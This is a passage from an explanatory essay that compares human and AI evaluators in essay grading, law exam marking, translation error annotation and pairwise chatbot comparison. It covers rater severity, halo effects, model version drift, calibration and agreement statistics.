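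A researcher who wants to know how judges or models decide cases in general needs a sample of cases as well as a sample of respondents. All 31 judges decided the same war crimes appeal, so testing more judges on it would reveal little about how sympathy affects judges in other cases. The 61 judges in the car accident experiment showed no sympathy effect.

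## Essay grading: human rater studies applied to models

Research on essay grading has better data than the court experiments, which couldn't show how consistent any one judge was. For about a century, researchers have studied people who score the same essays and developed ways to tell which raters are too harsh or too easily swayed. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models.

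### Severity, halo and drift

Graders can differ in severity, with a severe grader giving lower scores on everything. They can also differ in how strongly they show a halo effect, where a good overall impression of an essay also raises its grammar score. Drift is a change in a grader's standards over time, for example between the first exam in a pile and the last.

Grades alone don't show how severe an examiner is. The University Post, a newspaper at the University of Copenhagen, reported on a former law student who obtained the grades that 734 law examiners gave between 2021 and 2024. In several subjects, examiners' averages differed by more than four points on a scale from −3 to 12. One examiner gave 51 students an average of 1.57, below the pass mark. But the examiners graded different students, so a low average could come from a strict examiner or a weak group.

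Researchers can separate the two if some graders score the same essays. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which describes a grader's choice between a score k and the next lower score:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = essay quality − item difficulty − grader severity − step k

The item is what is scored, such as "argument" or "grammar". The step term reflects the difficulty of moving from one score to the next, since the top score may be harder to reach than a middle one.

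Suppose a grader is choosing between a 3 and a 4 for an essay's argument. The essay's quality is 2, the item's difficulty is 0.5, the grader's severity is 0.5 and the step from 3 to 4 is 1. The log odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. The table changes one of these values at a time.

| Change | Log odds | Chance of the higher of the two scores |
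|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Better essay (quality 3) | +1 | 73% |
| Harder item (difficulty 1.5) | −1 | 27% |
| Stricter grader (severity 1.5) | −1 | 27% |
| Choice between 4 and 5 (step 2) | −1 | 27% |

A harder item and a stricter grader have the same effect on a single score. Comparing scores across many essays distinguishes the two, because a hard item lowers scores from every grader, while a strict grader gives lower scores on every item.

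### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

In August 2026, the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli published *LLM Judges as Raters*, which audits twelve models as if they were human graders. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

The essays came from two public collections. The first supplied 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, which gives up to 200 points for each of five skills. An online practice service provided one set of human scores for each essay. The second supplied 1,400 English essays from four sets in a 2012 research competition. Two trained people had independently scored each of these essays.

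The models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba, and all are behind the current best models. Each scored every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English essays were scored. The models had to answer within 100 tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to reason first. The audit cost about $460.

The table shows the results for the Portuguese essays. The typical error is the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors.

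| Model | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 |
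| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The most lenient and the most severe model were 219 points apart, yet all twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation can't detect severity, because it stays the same when someone adds or subtracts a fixed number from every score. If people give three essays 500, 600 and 700 points and a model gives them 300, 400 and 500, the correlation is a perfect 1. (The same difference between correlation and agreement matters in scoring translations.)

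The typical error includes severity, and a little arithmetic separates it from the rest:

typical error² = average difference² + remaining error²

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest typical error of the twelve models, at 243 points. This combines a severity of 189 points with a remaining error of 153 points (243² ≈ 189² + 153²), and that remaining error is the smallest of the twelve. Rejecting the model for its total error would therefore have ruled out the one that came closest to the human scores after correcting for severity.

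### How much human graders differ

On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained people differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven graders will usually have a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people. Every model was harsher than the people on all four sets.

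How severely a model grades depends partly on its instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring guide, about 95% of pairs of models kept their order of severity, compared with only 78% for the English guide. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that a detailed scoring guide could move the same model's scores closer to human scores or further from them. With only a brief instruction, Llama 3.1 70B scored one collection of essays 0.39 points below people on a six-level scale, and the full guide reduced the gap to 0.05. On another collection, where each essay received six separate scores from 1 to 5, the full guide widened the gap from 0.66 to 0.83.

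Other researchers have found that models grade essays too generously, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each model, scoring guide and kind of essay.

Severity can also vary with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this pattern would appear with any second grader, because an essay with a very high human score may have had a generous grader, so the next score is likely to be lower.

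The English essays allowed a better test because Sunkavalli could sort them by one person's scores and compare the models' scores with the other person's. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third. On the fourth, a set of long narratives, they were more generous to the better essays than to the weaker ones.

### New versions and repeated scoring

Fatigue doesn't affect a model with fixed weights, but the company that runs the model may replace it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same company. Four of the pairs were successive versions in one product line.

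| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a new version made no difference, an essay's score would be as likely to rise as to fall. Sunkavalli therefore flipped the signs of the score changes at random many times to see how large a shift could arise by chance. All five observed shifts were larger than chance would plausibly produce.

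A new version of a model is a different grader, but to a school whose software updates automatically, the change would look like drift in the same grader. With the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the students' average would fall by 133 points even if they wrote just as well as before. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave it unchanged.

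A school could check for such shifts by having each new model version score the same set of essays. With 20 essays, it would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays.

Scoring an essay several times and averaging the results solves a different problem. Researchers measure the stability of the average with

dependability = essay variance / (essay variance + noise variance / number of scores)

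Noise here is the variation among one model's scores for the same essay. For the whole group of models, the variance is 13,716 for essays and 1,877 for noise, which gives a dependability of 0.88 for a single score and 0.96 for an average of three. Sunkavalli set a target of 0.80, which nine models reached with one score and the other three with two.

Stable scores are easy to get because noise made up only 8% of the variation in scores. Differences in severity made up 17%, and the models' disagreements about particular essays made up another 14%. Averaging three scores from the same model cuts the variation from noise to a third but doesn't change the other two. A model can therefore be almost perfectly consistent and still wrong, like Grader A in the earlier example, who misjudged the same two essays on every reading.

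Sunkavalli compared the models' typical error on the English essays with the typical error between the two trained raters. Even after averaging, the best model did worse than the second rater on three of the four sets. The largest gap was 3.54 points for the model against 1.88 for the second rater. On the remaining set, which contained long narratives, the model did slightly better, with 2.63 against 2.74.

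Even an accurate score may not measure what matters. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Any two people will mark it alike, but the result is weak evidence of how well the student writes.

### What calibration can fix

The obvious remedy for severity is to have people score a small sample of essays, calculate the average difference between their scores and the model's, and adjust the model's other scores by that amount. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the sample, in an analysis added after the pre-registered ones.

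| Correction | Typical error, average of the models |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Average difference, from 30 essays | 162 |
| Average difference, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Straight-line formula, from 100 essays | 154 |

Ten essays brought most of the benefit. Beyond that, the error hardly fell, and the correlation explains why. If a straight-line formula converts the model's scores into predictions of the human scores, the smallest error it can achieve is

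smallest typical error = standard deviation of human scores × √(1 − correlation²)

Sunkavalli's figures imply a standard deviation of about 180 points. With a correlation of 0.52, near the average for the twelve models, the formula gives 154, which matches the test result. Correlation ignores severity, but it shows how much error will remain after correcting for severity, and a larger sample of human-scored essays can't reduce that error.

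Someone who gave every essay the average human score, without reading any of them, would have a typical error of 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. That is smaller than the average uncorrected model's error and not much larger than the corrected models' errors. Flaws in the human scores may account for part of the models' error. The collection doesn't record who graded each essay or how many people did, and a careless human score counts as a model error here.

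The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed according to the human score but failed according to Nova Lite. Correcting its scores with 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so Nova Lite still got about one essay in four wrong. On one of the English sets, with one trained rater's scores as the standard, the median uncorrected model wrongly failed 66% of all essays, while the other trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

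Kucia and colleagues also recommend small human-scored samples. In their data, a small sample was often enough to show that a model graded grammar and conventions too harshly, but detecting bias in content or organization scores usually took many more essays. However, their test only checks whether the bias differs from zero, and a sample large enough for that may still be too small to measure the bias accurately.

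### Why the halo result reversed

Halo is harder to measure than severity. People who argue well often have good grammar too, so a grader who gives high scores for both may be right. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the item and the grader's severity, then examined the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a grader's grammar and argument scores tend to differ from the predictions in the same direction on the same essays, the differences correlate, which suggests halo.

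Models looked worse than people in the pre-registered comparison. The models' leftover correlation averaged 0.26 across the five skills in the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli had to take the human figure from two of the English sets, because only those had separate scores for each quality from known graders. The human correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, averaging 0.15. The difference just exceeded Sunkavalli's preset margin of 0.10.

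But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, for different qualities. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 AI models score the same English essays for the same qualities as the people had, and fitted one Rasch model to everyone's scores for each set of essays.

| | First English set | Second English set |
|---|---|---|
| People, analyzed alone | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.26 |
| People, analyzed with the models | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
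| Models, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Models, range | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.58 |

No model now showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained human raters, and treats the question as open.

The people's correlations rose steeply although their scores hadn't changed, probably because the Rasch model estimates an essay's quality only from the graders' scores. Suppose two people both love an essay and give it high scores for everything. If theirs are the only scores, the essay's estimated quality is high, so the predicted scores are close to the ones they gave. If eleven AI models also give the essay middling scores, the estimate drops to average, and both people's scores are above the prediction on every quality. The first analysis had therefore hidden whatever overall impressions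 the two people shared.

The second analysis may be unfair in the other direction. Eleven of the thirteen graders were models, so the estimate of quality mostly reflected their opinion, and an impression the models shared would be hard to detect. A fairer test would use similar numbers of people and models, or have a separate panel judge quality. Registering the test in advance would also help, since Sunkavalli ran this one after seeing the first result and might not have done so if that result had favored the models.

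The halo effect in models seems easy to reduce, however large it is compared with people's. When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate request, without seeing their other scores, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Law exams

Studies of law exams report much closer agreement between models and people. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, had a model regrade exams in four subjects from leading US law schools. The model was GPT-5, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*. When it had a detailed scoring guide, its scores correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93. Co-author Daniel Schwarcz gave the usual range as about 0.80 to 0.90 in ABA Journal's *Generative AI Is Now Capable of Grading Law School Exams* (2026). Another co-author, Eric Posner, also ran the court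 experiments on models.

By the calibration formula, a correlation of 0.93 leaves a typical error of 0.37 standard deviations after correction, and a correlation of 0.80 leaves 0.60. The typical error for Sunkavalli's models would have been about 0.85. GPT-5 had some advantage because it worked from the professors' own scoring guides, so the higher correlations don't show that law exams are easier to grade.

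Correlation is also more informative for law exams than for ENEM, because many law schools grade on a curve. If a model grades the whole class five points too low, the ranking stays the same and so do the final grades. The model's severity would matter if a professor graded half the class and the model graded the rest, or if the exam had a fixed pass mark.

The professors had graded their own students' exams, so the correlations measure how closely GPT-5 matched one professor's grades, which another professor might dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that GPT-5 sometimes agreed with a professor's grades almost as closely as the professor did when regrading the same exams later. That is a demanding comparison, though people who regrade their own exams may repeat their own biases. Schwarcz said in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can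 Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that nobody yet knew whether models graded law exams as reliably as people.

Comparing how professors and models grade essays would require several of each to grade the same answers. *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968) reports the human half of such an experiment. Professors at 16 law schools each graded the same 80 answers to a contracts question, and they agreed closely.

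In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version with both people and models. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. Each grader had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

One Thai examiner averaged 4.7 points and the other two averaged 6.3. That gap is about 17% of the scale, far larger than the 1% between the trained graders of the English essays. It is similar to the smallest spread among Sunkavalli's models. The Thai examiners had not practiced together, so the human baseline for severity may depend heavily on training. The averages of the three models the researchers studied most closely differed by less than 0.3 points.

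Most of the gap between the examiners came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The stricter examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, and the others gave them between 6 and 8. The rules didn't specify how to treat the omission. A single severity term would describe the stricter examiner badly, because their scores on the other 12 answers were less than a point below the other examiners' scores.

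Chance-corrected agreement was 0.36 among the three examiners and 0.77 among the three models. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79. Of the 26 models, 22 scored the disputed answers about as generously as the two lenient examiners, and none matched the strict examiner's interpretation. The models' closer agreement thus came mainly from interpreting an ambiguous rule the same way. An exam board that chose its model by agreement with the average examiner would adopt the majority interpretation without anyone having decided that it was right.

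### Informal and non-native phrasing

A correction for average severity treats all students alike, so it can't remove a penalty that falls only on some of them. Jadhav and colleagues added spelling and grammar errors to students' answers, and also rewrote the answers in informal English or with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal mathematics answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". They instructed the models not to penalize informal or non-standard English.

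| Change to the essay answers | LLaMA's penalty, on a 10-point scale | Qwen's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, punctuation and grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Both models penalized tone and phrasing more than errors. In mathematics and programming, the only statistically clear penalty was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models associate informal language with poor work because they learned mostly from formal writing, but the experiment didn't test this.

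Some of the essay penalty may be legitimate, because an argument can lose precision when someone rewrites it in slang, whereas a mathematical step stays the same. The study reports no independent check that the rewritten essays kept their full meaning.

The study also has no human baseline for these penalties. People had set one score for each question, but the study does not report anyone grading the rewritten answers. Teachers might penalize slang more or less than the models did. The trainee teachers in Kiel and Basel lowered their scores for argument because of spelling errors, but they graded different essays, with no informal or non-native rewrites. A direct comparison would give human graders the same rewritten answers and the same instruction to ignore style, with each person seeing only one version of an answer.

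## Translation: translators, annotators and models under one error scheme

Essay graders often disagree because a scoring guide leaves room for interpretation. Translation offers a firmer check because annotators can compare a translation with its source and mark each error. Researchers have used these marks to study both translators and annotators. Annotators score human translations alongside machine translations of the same source. Researchers can also have a model annotate the translations and see whether it marks the same errors as the human annotators.

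### Two ways of marking errors

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights each error and labels its category, such as grammar or omission, and its severity. A major error could mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. A formula then converts these labels into a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard weights of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for punctuation.

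Suppose a German notice says the pharmacy is closed on Mondays but Dr. Weber will gladly help customers on Tuesday. The translation reads "The pharmacy is closed on Sundays, but Dr. Weber will gladly helps you on Tuesday", with no period at the end.

| Error | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sundays" for "Mondays" | mistranslation | major | 5 |
| "helps" for "help" | grammar | minor | 1 |
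| missing period | punctuation | minor | 0.1 |

The total penalty is 6.1, which researchers usually report as a score of −6.1. An annotator who found the same three errors but rated the wrong day as minor would give −2.1, so two people can find the same errors and still give very different scores.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. The annotator highlights each error and marks it as major or minor, without assigning a category, then scores the translation from 0 to 100. The guidelines suggest 67 to 94 for a translation with only minor errors and 6 to 66 for one with major errors. The pharmacy notice could reasonably get any score from 6 to 66.

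### How human translations ranked in 2025

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for translation systems. In 2025, its organizers hired professional agencies to translate the texts, and annotators scored the agencies' translations alongside those of about 18 systems for each language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group for six of the 15 language pairs that had one. A group contains entries whose ranks the scores could not clearly separate.

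Annotators used ESA for 13 of these pairs.

| Languages | Human translation | Best system | Rank of human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
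| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |

Annotators used MQM for the other two language pairs. The human translation ranked first in Japanese-to-Chinese translation and shared the top group with two systems in English-to-Korean.

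Comparing one human translation with the best of 18 systems puts the translator at a disadvantage, because with so many entries one system may come out ahead partly by luck. Luck can't explain the Russian result, where eight systems ranked clearly above the human translation. But each result describes one agency's work, and another agency might have done better. Kocmi and colleagues add that the translations may not have received as much editing as a published book or a sworn legal translation would.

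Some of the conditions favored people. For news, social media and speech, the organizers chose texts they expected to be difficult for machines. For Czech videos, the translators first corrected the automatic transcript by watching the video, while the systems got the uncorrected transcript and the video. Eight systems still ranked above the human translation from Czech to German.

The scores are more reliable for some languages than for others. When annotators scored the same English-to-Icelandic texts, their scores had an average correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.23 for English to Chinese. A single annotator scored all the Czech-to-German translations. The ten-point human lead in Icelandic is therefore better established than the human losses in Chinese and German.

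For Serbian, a translation researcher checked the official annotations and found nonexistent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. The researcher then re-annotated nine versions of each of 40 documents, also marking exceptionally idiomatic passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system in most of the competition, still had a higher score and fewer errors than the human translation. But about 4% of the words in the human translation were in exceptionally idiomatic passages, compared with roughly 3.5% for Gemini. GemTrans, a weaker system, reached 5.7% despite making many grammatical agreement errors. A scheme that only subtracts points for errors does not measure how idiomatic a translation is.

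In the previous year's competition, people were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs (64%) (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The languages and texts also changed between the two years, so the fall from 64% to 40% doesn't measure how much the systems improved.

### The errors in human translations

ESA records no error categories, so the 2025 scores can't be used to identify the kinds of mistakes the translators made, but earlier MQM data can. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined human translations for nine language pairs from the 2022 to 2024 competitions. Annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of segments (typically sentences or paragraphs), depending on the language pair.

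Translators added content that wasn't in the source in all nine pairs, and left some of the source text untranslated in seven. Three pairs had a separate category for names, which accounted for 3%, 7% and 15% of the errors. Many other errors were matters of style or mistranslations that fit no narrower category. A combination of people and systems would need the two to make different errors, but these figures cover only human translations, so they don't show whether that is the case.

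Kim and colleagues also report that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of three in 2024. This is consistent with human translations being in the top group for 7 of 11 pairs in 2024, because ranking first is a stricter standard than being in the top group and the MQM data covered only three pairs.

### Translating from scratch or correcting a machine

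WMT (2026) changed the human baseline by encouraging translators to post-edit, or correct, a machine translation instead of starting from the source alone. It also planned to have no human translation for many language pairs. A post-edited text shows what a person and a machine can do together, so it can't measure unaided human ability.

*In the Blind* (2026), by a team that took part, recalculates the human scores for 44 entries across 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch came first. Post-edited translation came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. Counting by document gives speech much more weight, because each spoken clip was both one segment and one document, while a software document could contain dozens of segments. Post-edited translations ranked higher by document because they scored better on speech than on other texts.

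This ranking is less informative than the one from 2025 because it pools all 16 language pairs, and human translations existed for only six of them. An entry's position therefore depends partly on which languages it covered. The ranking does suggest that people translating from scratch can still compete with recent systems, at least in those six pairs.

In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI evaluator ranked the two kinds of human translation in the opposite order, giving post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch 13.3. Post-editing may produce more polished text, or the evaluator may rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the source, as machine translations tend to, and penalize a translator's freer choices. The high human scores for translation from scratch favor the second explanation,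 but a proper test would compare both kinds on the same texts.

### How much annotators agree

Annotators' scores need a measure of agreement that works for numbers and not just for pass or fail. Krippendorff's alpha compares how much annotators differ on the same translation with how much scores differ in general:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between scores for the same translation. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever translations they belong to. Alpha is 1 if the annotators agree perfectly, 0 if they agree only as much as they would by chance, and negative if they systematically disagree.

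Suppose one annotator gives three translations 90, 70 and 50, and another gives them 80, 70 and 60. The squared differences are 100, 0 and 100, which average about 67. The average squared difference across all pairs of the six scores is 400, so alpha is 1 − 67/400, or 0.83. If the second annotator had been harsher and given 60, 50 and 40, alpha would fall to 0.27, though the two sets of scores would still be perfectly correlated.

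Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues use this threshold but say it may be unrealistic for a task as subjective as marking translation errors.

### People and four models mark the same translations

The Apple study compared people with four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. All four are behind the current best models, and the researchers switched off or limited reasoning in the three open ones. Each model received an adapted version of the annotators' guidelines.

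The translations came from the 2023 and 2025 WMT competitions and from a collection of web pages in 70 language pairs. The 2023 translations were from English to German and from Chinese to English, and three people had independently marked each one under MQM.

The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of marks with the F1 score. If every match is one to one, this is

F1 = 2 × matching marks / total marks by both annotators

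If two people each mark ten errors and five of them match, their F1 is 10/20, or 0.5. Two highlights only had to share one character to match. The table shows the overlap on the 2023 texts, with the range across the four models. In every row but the first, the severity or category had to match too.

| Errors compared | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
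| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |

People agreed with one another on only about half of the errors, even with such a loose definition of a match. The best models came close to them on major errors, and GPT-OSS-120B matched them on mistranslations. All four models did much worse on minor errors. This weakness will matter more as translation systems improve, because there will be fewer major errors by which to compare the best systems.

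Different answer formats nearly spoiled the comparison. People highlight an error on a screen, but the models had to give the positions of its first and last characters. At least 80% of the positions they gave did not match the words they quoted. The researchers therefore ignored the positions and searched for the quoted words, because using the positions would mostly have measured how well the models count characters.

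### Where models agreed with people as much as people did

On the 2023 texts, people's overall scores agreed with one another more than the models' scores agreed with people's, except that Gemini was on a par with people for Chinese-to-English translation. The researchers measured each model's agreement by replacing one of the three people with the model and calculating alpha for the new group. This slightly overstates the models' agreement, because the two remaining people's agreement with each other still counts toward the result.

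The web pages had only two human scores per translation, so they did not have this problem. The table shows the number of language pairs in which one kind of agreement was clearly higher.

| Model | Model–human agreement higher | Human–human agreement higher | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 7 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 18 | 42 |
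| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 55 | 12 |

Twenty of Gemini's 25 wins came from the 32 pairs that did not include English, where people agreed with one another least. Its win total may therefore overstate how well it could substitute for a human annotator. Nearly all the alphas in the 70 pairs were below 0.667, for both people and models.

On the 2025 texts, where annotators used ESA, people did better than Gemini. Across 44 combinations of language pair and text type, Gemini's agreement with people was clearly higher than people's agreement with each other in 8 and clearly lower in 20.

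The models' worst failure was in Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety shared by Arabic speakers across countries. Under the guidelines, such translations should get a zero, and people scored them that way consistently, with alphas above 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave them high scores, which made their alphas with people negative. The WMT organizers' automatic ranking had a similar problem. It put Shy-hunyuan-MT first for Egyptian Arabic, but people gave that system 3.2 points out of 100.

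### Why matching unreliable annotators proves little

A simple model shows how human disagreement lowers the bar. Assume that each translation has a true quality, that all annotators are equally reliable, and that nobody's mistakes are related to anyone else's, including the model's. Then

model–human correlation = model's correlation with true quality × √(human–human correlation)

A model matches people when the left side equals the human–human correlation, so

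correlation with true quality needed to match people = √(human–human correlation)

| Correlation between two people | Model's correlation with true quality needed to match them |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 |

A model has to be accurate to match annotators whose scores correlate with each other at 0.8, but even a poor model can match them if that correlation is 0.1. In the Apple study, human agreement was close to zero or negative for English to Hindi and English to Thai, so matching it would be almost no evidence that a model is accurate. Almaghout and colleagues themselves warn against treating higher agreement as proof that a model can replace people. Low human reliability also undermines formal tests of whether a model can replace annotators.

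Low agreement doesn't prove that a model is bad either. By the same formula, a model whose scores matched the true quality of every translation would correlate at only 0.55 with people who correlate at 0.3 with one another. In Hindi and Thai, Gemini agreed much more with one of the two rounds of human annotation than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that the other round was faulty and that models could help find such problems. Using models this way is reasonable for deciding which annotations to check, but agreement alone can't establish which round was right.

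Researchers can avoid relying on annotators' agreement by planting errors in known places. Kim and colleagues planted seven kinds of error, such as a wrong name or an added "not", to make matched pairs of good and flawed translations. Native speakers who saw both versions with the source preferred the good one 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. The test was easy because comparing two versions draws attention to the difference.

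Kim and colleagues used the same pairs to test whether a flawed human reference would distort the scores of automatic metrics. These programs score a system's translation partly by comparing it with the reference. They report that no metric reliably detected wrong names. But one simple metric, which counts shared sequences of characters, scored systems' translations 43 points higher on average when the reference contained the wrong names. Changing only a name could hardly raise the score that much, so those references probably differed in other ways too, which makes the result for names less reliable than the others.

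### Choosing a gender when the source gives none

Marking errors one translation at a time can also miss a bias that only appears across many translations. English speakers can write "The doctor finished the shift early" without specifying the doctor's gender, but a German translator normally has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin". Either can be correct, so an annotator may mark no errors even if a system chooses the masculine form in 95 of 100 such sentences.

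Translation models often choose masculine forms when the source is ambiguous. Kocmi and colleagues report that leading systems still had trouble with gender in some languages on the 2025 competition test sets that targeted particular weaknesses.

Janiça Hackenbuchner and colleagues have studied which words in an ambiguous sentence lead people and models toward one gender. They asked people what gender they associated with a person in the sentence and which words gave them that impression. For a translation model, they compared the two possible forms:

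preference for masculine = log P(masculine form | source) − log P(feminine form | source)

They then estimated how much each source word contributed to the model's preference. The words that contributed most overlapped noticeably with those that people pointed out.

The overlap suggests that models pick up some of the same associations as people, but the two measurements are quite different. The people reported their own impressions, and Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers showed how unreliable such reports can be. The model's figures are estimates of influence, which also need checking against its behavior. Researchers could test both people and the model more directly with a matched pair, changing "The doctor left early for football practice" to "The doctor left early for ballet practice" to see whether the chosen gender changes.

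Also, the people in this research gave their impressions of a sentence rather than translating it. A German translator may use a masculine form because it is the traditional default, without picturing a man. Few studies have given professional translators and models the same ambiguous sentences to translate, so it is unclear whether models choose masculine forms more often than translators do.

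## Comparing chatbot answers: human and AI evaluators shown the same pairs

Annotators can't check a chatbot's advice on improving posture against a source text, as they can with a translation. Developers therefore often use pairwise evaluation, in which an evaluator sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Developers combine many of these verdicts to rank chatbots, and also train models on them. An evaluator's severity matters less here than in essay grading, because a strict evaluator is strict with both answers. But one answer has to come first, and the order should not affect the verdict.

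### Swapping the order

The order-swap probe shows each pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped the second time. Suppose two evaluators each see 100 pairs in both orders and never declare a tie.

| | Evaluator P | Evaluator Q |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the same answer both times | 80 pairs | 80 pairs |
| Picked the first position both times | 18 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Picked the second position both times | 2 pairs | 10 pairs |
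| Share of all 200 verdicts for the first position | 58% | 50% |

Both evaluators are 80% consistent, but P favors the first position, while Q's inconsistency is only noise. Q probably guessed on more than the 20 pairs where its verdict changed. A guesser picks the same answer twice half the time, so 20 changed verdicts suggest about 40 guesses. Showing each pair in both orders and counting changed verdicts as ties keeps P's bias out of the ranking.

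In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran this probe on people and GPT-4 while comparing 30 chatbots in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote the questions, which covered health, finance and local culture. Annotators compared the answers on a smartphone and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, got the same options and similar instructions. The researchers repeated a tenth of the pairs with the answers in reverse order. The annotators and GPT-4 were both over 90% consistent on average, and neither favored the first or second position.

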